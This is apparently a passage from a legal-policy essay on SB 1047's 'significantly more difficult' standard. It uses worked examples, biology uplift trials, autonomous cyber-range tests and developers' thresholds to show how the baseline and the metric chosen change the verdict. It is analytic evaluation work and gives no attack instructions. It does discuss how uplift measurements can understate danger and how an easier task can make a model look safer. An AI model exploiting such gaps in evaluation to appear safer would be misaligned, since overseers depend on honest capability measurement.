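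How much one model's lead over another matters depends on when attackers need a model. Suppose Acme releases its model on January 1 and Zenith releases its own on April 1. Criminals start preparing an attack on January 1 and black out the grid on July 1. If they needed a model only in June, to write the final program, they could have used Zenith's and kept to their schedule, so Acme's three-month lead made no difference. If they needed a model from the first day and could do nothing without one, then without Acme's they would have started in April and caused the blackout on October 1.

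In that second version, Acme's model brought the blackout forward by three months. A court could treat this as causing the blackout, or only as causing it to happen sooner. But a delay may prevent the attack altogether, because it gives the utility more time to fix its software. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

Suppose the utility has a 10% chance each month (an invented figure) of fixing the flaw the criminals rely on, and the criminals have no other way in. Using the earlier 72%, the chance that the blackout would have happened anyway after a delay of *m* months is 0.72 × 0.90ᵐ.

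| Delay without Acme's model | Chance that the blackout would have happened anyway | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | No |
| 2 months | 58% | No |
| 3 months | 52% | No |
| 4 months | 47% | Yes |
| 6 months | 38% | Yes |
| 7 months | 34% | Yes |

The result changes between three months and four, and the published measurements differ by much more than that. Epoch AI puts the average gap on its general index since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. A lawyer could win the case by persuading the court to use one index rather than another. These figures are all averages or comparisons of overall scores, so none of them measures the delay that a particular group of criminals would have faced.

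The delay also gets shorter the later the criminals start. If Acme leads by four months, criminals who start on the day of its release would otherwise have had to wait four months, and Acme loses. If they start a month later, they would have had to wait only three, and Acme wins. Acme's carelessness and the damage are the same in both cases. It seems strange for the victims' compensation to depend on when the criminals started work, though the but-for test requires this if these odds are the only evidence.

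A developer can use this timing to its advantage by restricting a model only while it has no rival. This could also benefit the public, since a restriction is most effective when there is no substitute. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with the months utilities may need to install a fix.

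People will disagree about when such a restriction has stopped being useful. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that the debate about Mythos Preview no longer mattered because of progress in open-weight models. That was probably too early, since GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that month, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came closer in August, but Epoch AI still placed it five points below Mythos Preview on its cybersecurity index.

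Whether the window can reopen depends on how the rival released its model. If Zenith runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it or add a safeguard in May, and Acme can then no longer argue that criminals could have used Zenith's model for an attack in June. If Zenith published the weights in April, criminals keep their copies whatever Zenith does next, so Acme can still make that argument.

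## How "significantly more difficult" can be measured

The examples so far have mostly used the attackers' chance of success to measure how difficult it is to cause a blackout. But a crime can also be more difficult because it takes longer, costs more or requires more skill. SB 1047's drafters didn't specify which of these counted, and the choice can change whether a harm qualifies as significantly more difficult without a model.

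### Success, time, cost and skill

Suppose a group plans to attack a power grid, either with a new covered model or without any covered model. The figures below are invented. As before, the hypothetical threshold for "significantly more difficult" is three times as difficult.

| Measure | No covered model | With the new model | Change | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2 times as high | No |
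| Time | 12 months | 2 months | 6 times as fast | Yes |
| Cost | $1 million | $600,000 | 1.7 times as cheap | No |
| Skill | Four experienced hackers | Four computer science students | No agreed scale | Unclear |

The new model counts as hazardous if difficulty is measured by time, but as safe if it is measured by cost or the chance of success. Skill may be the most important measure, since there are far more students than experienced hackers, but it has no natural unit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts hacking tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, but this ranking doesn't show whether a step from one level to the next is "significant".

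The measures also affect one another. If criminals can keep trying, a cheap model can make up for a low success rate. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose an $85 attempt works half the time and a $1.19 attempt works 5% of the time (both rates are invented). The expensive model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but each success costs $170, compared with about $24 for the cheap model. Which figure matters depends on the target, since a failed attack may alert the utility and rule out a second attempt.

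A success rate means little unless the resource limit is also reported. Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes how difficult a task it can solve.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can replace invented figures with real ones by running an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something. Most published trials concern biology. The largest one set in a laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus.

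A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might also be more capable or motivated. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, so their expectations couldn't influence the scores.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. With so few successes, luck could easily explain the difference, so Hong and colleagues also gave a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. It ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a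 half. If "significantly more difficult" means that people are three times as likely to succeed with a model as without one, the interval just excludes an effect that large.

"Significant" has a different meaning in statistics, where a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Statistical significance describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. In a trial with enough people, the difference between 19% and 20% could be statistically significant, while a threefold improvement in a trial with eight people might not be.

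The comparison group determines the baseline. Hong and colleagues blocked all AI models for the internet group, so they measured something close to the no-covered-model baseline, although this also excluded models too small for the bill to cover. People in the other group could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the trial measured the combined effect of access to all these models. If Acme and Zenith had been two of the three companies, the trial couldn't have shown the effect of one of them withdrawing its model.

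### What the trials found

The early trials found little effect. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organization RAND had teams plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts scored the plans and considered none viable, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post about the study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, gives a p-value of 0.64 for the gap between the two groups. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

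OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which ones had been written with GPT-4's help. The average score was 0.88 higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. People with GPT-4 worked no faster and didn't find the tasks any easier.

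That conclusion depended partly on a statistical correction. OpenAI tested many differences, some of which might look significant by chance, so it required stronger evidence for each. Walsh (2024) reports that critics questioned whether this was appropriate. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It also pointed out that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake here.

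Later models did better on written work. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, with safeguards removed from both models. Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53 times. These scores don't measure the chance that a plan would work, which could be close to zero even for a plan that scored 63%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

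If Sonnet 4's score is the baseline instead, Opus 4 improves on it by a factor of only 1.5 (63/42). Zenith would want this kind of comparison, although both models here came from the same company.

A later written study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because the researchers assigned 47 people to one condition each but had the other ten alternate between the two.

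After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all their laboratory tasks. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the written study's range.

This gap probably comes from the difference in tasks rather than the age of the models, since both studies used models from around mid-2025. A novice can copy a good answer into a written test, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. In a laboratory, the novice also has to notice that an answer is wrong and carry out the correct one by hand. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, warns against directly comparing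 estimates from written and laboratory studies.

The age of the models probably explains part of the change between the 2024 and 2025 written trials. The uplift under Deloitte's updated marking scheme was 1.53 times for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. The laboratory evidence is now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst case.

It also shows that measuring time and measuring success can lead to different conclusions. On a task that involved growing cells, people with AI models succeeded about six days sooner on average than the internet group. Their success rate was also higher, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference just missed statistical significance. A regulator who measured difficulty by time would find clearer evidence of uplift on this task than one who measured it by success.

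*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial that used a rival model as the comparison. It tested whether Reflection's model, Beam, gave novices more help than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in writing a plan for a biological weapon. The result wasn't statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might have helped equally. Establishing it would require a third group with neither model, or scores so low that nobody could have received much help.

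### The Zero Energy test

Some AI models can now carry out an attack without a person's help, which makes success and cost easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. The network's builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

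Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the two Astra models differed in speed and cost.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the attacker: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version of the model might do much worse against a company that was defending itself.

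Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol is the best safe model available. GPT-6.2 Astra then raises the chance of success from about zero to about 100%, which would count as a significant difference on almost any definition. If GPT-6 Astra is also available, GPT-6.2 Astra adds nothing measurable to the chance of success but makes the attack about 2.6 times as cheap and 2.8 times as fast. Both are just under the hypothetical threshold of three. (Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that about one time in twenty.)

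These figures compare the models with one another, not with human hackers working unaided, so they don't show how difficult the network would be without AI. The AI Security Institute estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete an earlier, easier simulation. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An estimate like that gives at least a rough idea of how much human work a model replaces.

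### Three meanings of "significantly"

People who agree on what to measure still have to decide how large a change is significant. They could set the threshold as a ratio, such as three times the chance of success, or as an absolute increase, such as ten percentage points. When two changes are compared, one can be larger as a ratio while the other is larger as an absolute increase.

| Change in the chance of success (invented) | Ratio | Absolute increase | Extra successes |
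|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateurs, from 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 times | 0.09 points | 9 if 10,000 people try |
| Skilled groups, from 10% to 30% | 3 times | 20 points | 2 if 10 groups try |

The amateurs' improvement is larger as a ratio, but the skilled groups' absolute increase is more than 200 times as large as the amateurs'. Neither measure shows how many more attacks to expect, because that also depends on how many people try. If only 100 amateurs try, the expected increase is less than a tenth of an attack.

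The ordinary meaning of "difficult" doesn't settle this. Something that works one time in a thousand is still extremely difficult, even if it used to work one time in ten thousand. But a law about catastrophes has to account for small chances, and a rule that required an increase of ten percentage points would exclude the amateurs.

A third meaning is a change in *who* can cause the harm. A regulator might ask which people have at least a 20% chance of success. In the example, the model brings skilled groups above that threshold but not amateurs. If the threshold is 0.05%, the model brings amateurs above it, while skilled groups were already well above it without the model. This approach matches how people usually talk about dangerous technology, but the result depends on which threshold the regulator chooses.

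*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of users. A single figure would hide the differences between them. Governments, for example, may get a smaller relative boost because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms if they have specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

### The thresholds developers use

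Developers have set these thresholds in different ways. For the 2025 trial of weapons plans, Anthropic considered the additional risk significant if the score was at least five times the internet group's, or if it rose by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below that limit, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out needing stricter safeguards.

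No model could have reached either of the upper thresholds in that trial. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, an increase of 75 percentage points. A ratio can only be large if the comparison group scores low enough, so making the task easier can make a model look less dangerous.

The small groups made the ratio uncertain too. Anthropic reported both the 25% and the 63% as plus or minus 13 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50/38) or as high as 6.3 times (76/12). That range includes both the acceptable limit and the level of serious concern.

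OpenAI's current tier for known biological threats applies when a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021. That sets the baseline, but "meaningful" is no more precise than "significantly". In its 2024 trial, OpenAI tried counting answers that scored at least 8 out of 10, and concluded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks involves no comparison. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. Because the threshold is absolute, the existence of a rival's equivalent model does not affect whether a model qualifies.

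### A trial with four groups

A trial designed for the case of Acme and Zenith would assign teams at random to four groups, all attacking the same simulated grid:

- one with no covered model;
- one with N, the older safe model;
- one with Acme's model;
- one with Zenith's model.

Comparing Acme's group with each of the others in turn would give the result for the no-covered-model, safe-model and this-model baselines. In the running example, the four groups would succeed 2%, 4%, 20% and 19% of the time.

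The number of teams needed in each group to detect a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two common conventions: a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell 20% from 19%, the trial would need

7.85 × (0.160 + 0.154) / 0.01² = about 24,600

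teams with each model. If each team had four members, that would be almost 200,000 people for the two groups. By comparison, Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected AI models to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. (The actual rates were so low that even this turned out to be too few.)

To apply a threshold of three times, the trial only has to show whether Acme's model makes success at least three times as likely as the alternative does. It doesn't have to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 19% one. The last column below comes from a similar calculation that uses the ratio of the two rates.

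| Baseline | Success rates compared | Teams per group to detect any difference | Teams per group to tell whether the ratio is above or below three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-covered-model | 20% and 2% | About 45 | About 290 |
| Safe-model | 20% and 4% | About 60 | About 840 |
| This-model | 20% and 19% | About 24,600 | About 60 |

The this-model comparison goes from the hardest to the easiest when the aim changes from finding the tiny difference between the models to showing that it is small. The safe-model comparison now needs the most teams, because its true ratio of five is fairly close to three.

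Even 840 teams per group would mean training a lot of people to attack power grids. OpenAI deliberately limited its 2024 trial partly because every repetition exposes more people to dangerous information. But if the models can attack without human help, evaluators can use repeated runs instead of teams. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 24,600 runs would cost about $4.1 million per model. These runs would show whether one model can do what the other does, but not how much either helps a person.

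One such near tie occurred on the AI Security Institute's hardest set of short hacking tasks, where Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%. By the same formula, it would take about 4,200 independent attempts with each model to be reasonably sure of detecting a real difference of that size.

Evaluators could need far fewer runs if they gave both models the same targets. Suppose Acme's model succeeds on every target that Zenith's does, and on one more in every hundred. About 800 targets would then be enough to detect the difference, because the evaluators can ignore those on which the models agree.

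The targets would have to be different networks, however, because repeated attacks on one network measure only how the models perform on that network. The AI Security Institute took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. At that rate, building 800 such networks one after another would take more than 300 years, so the evaluators would have to use much simpler ones.
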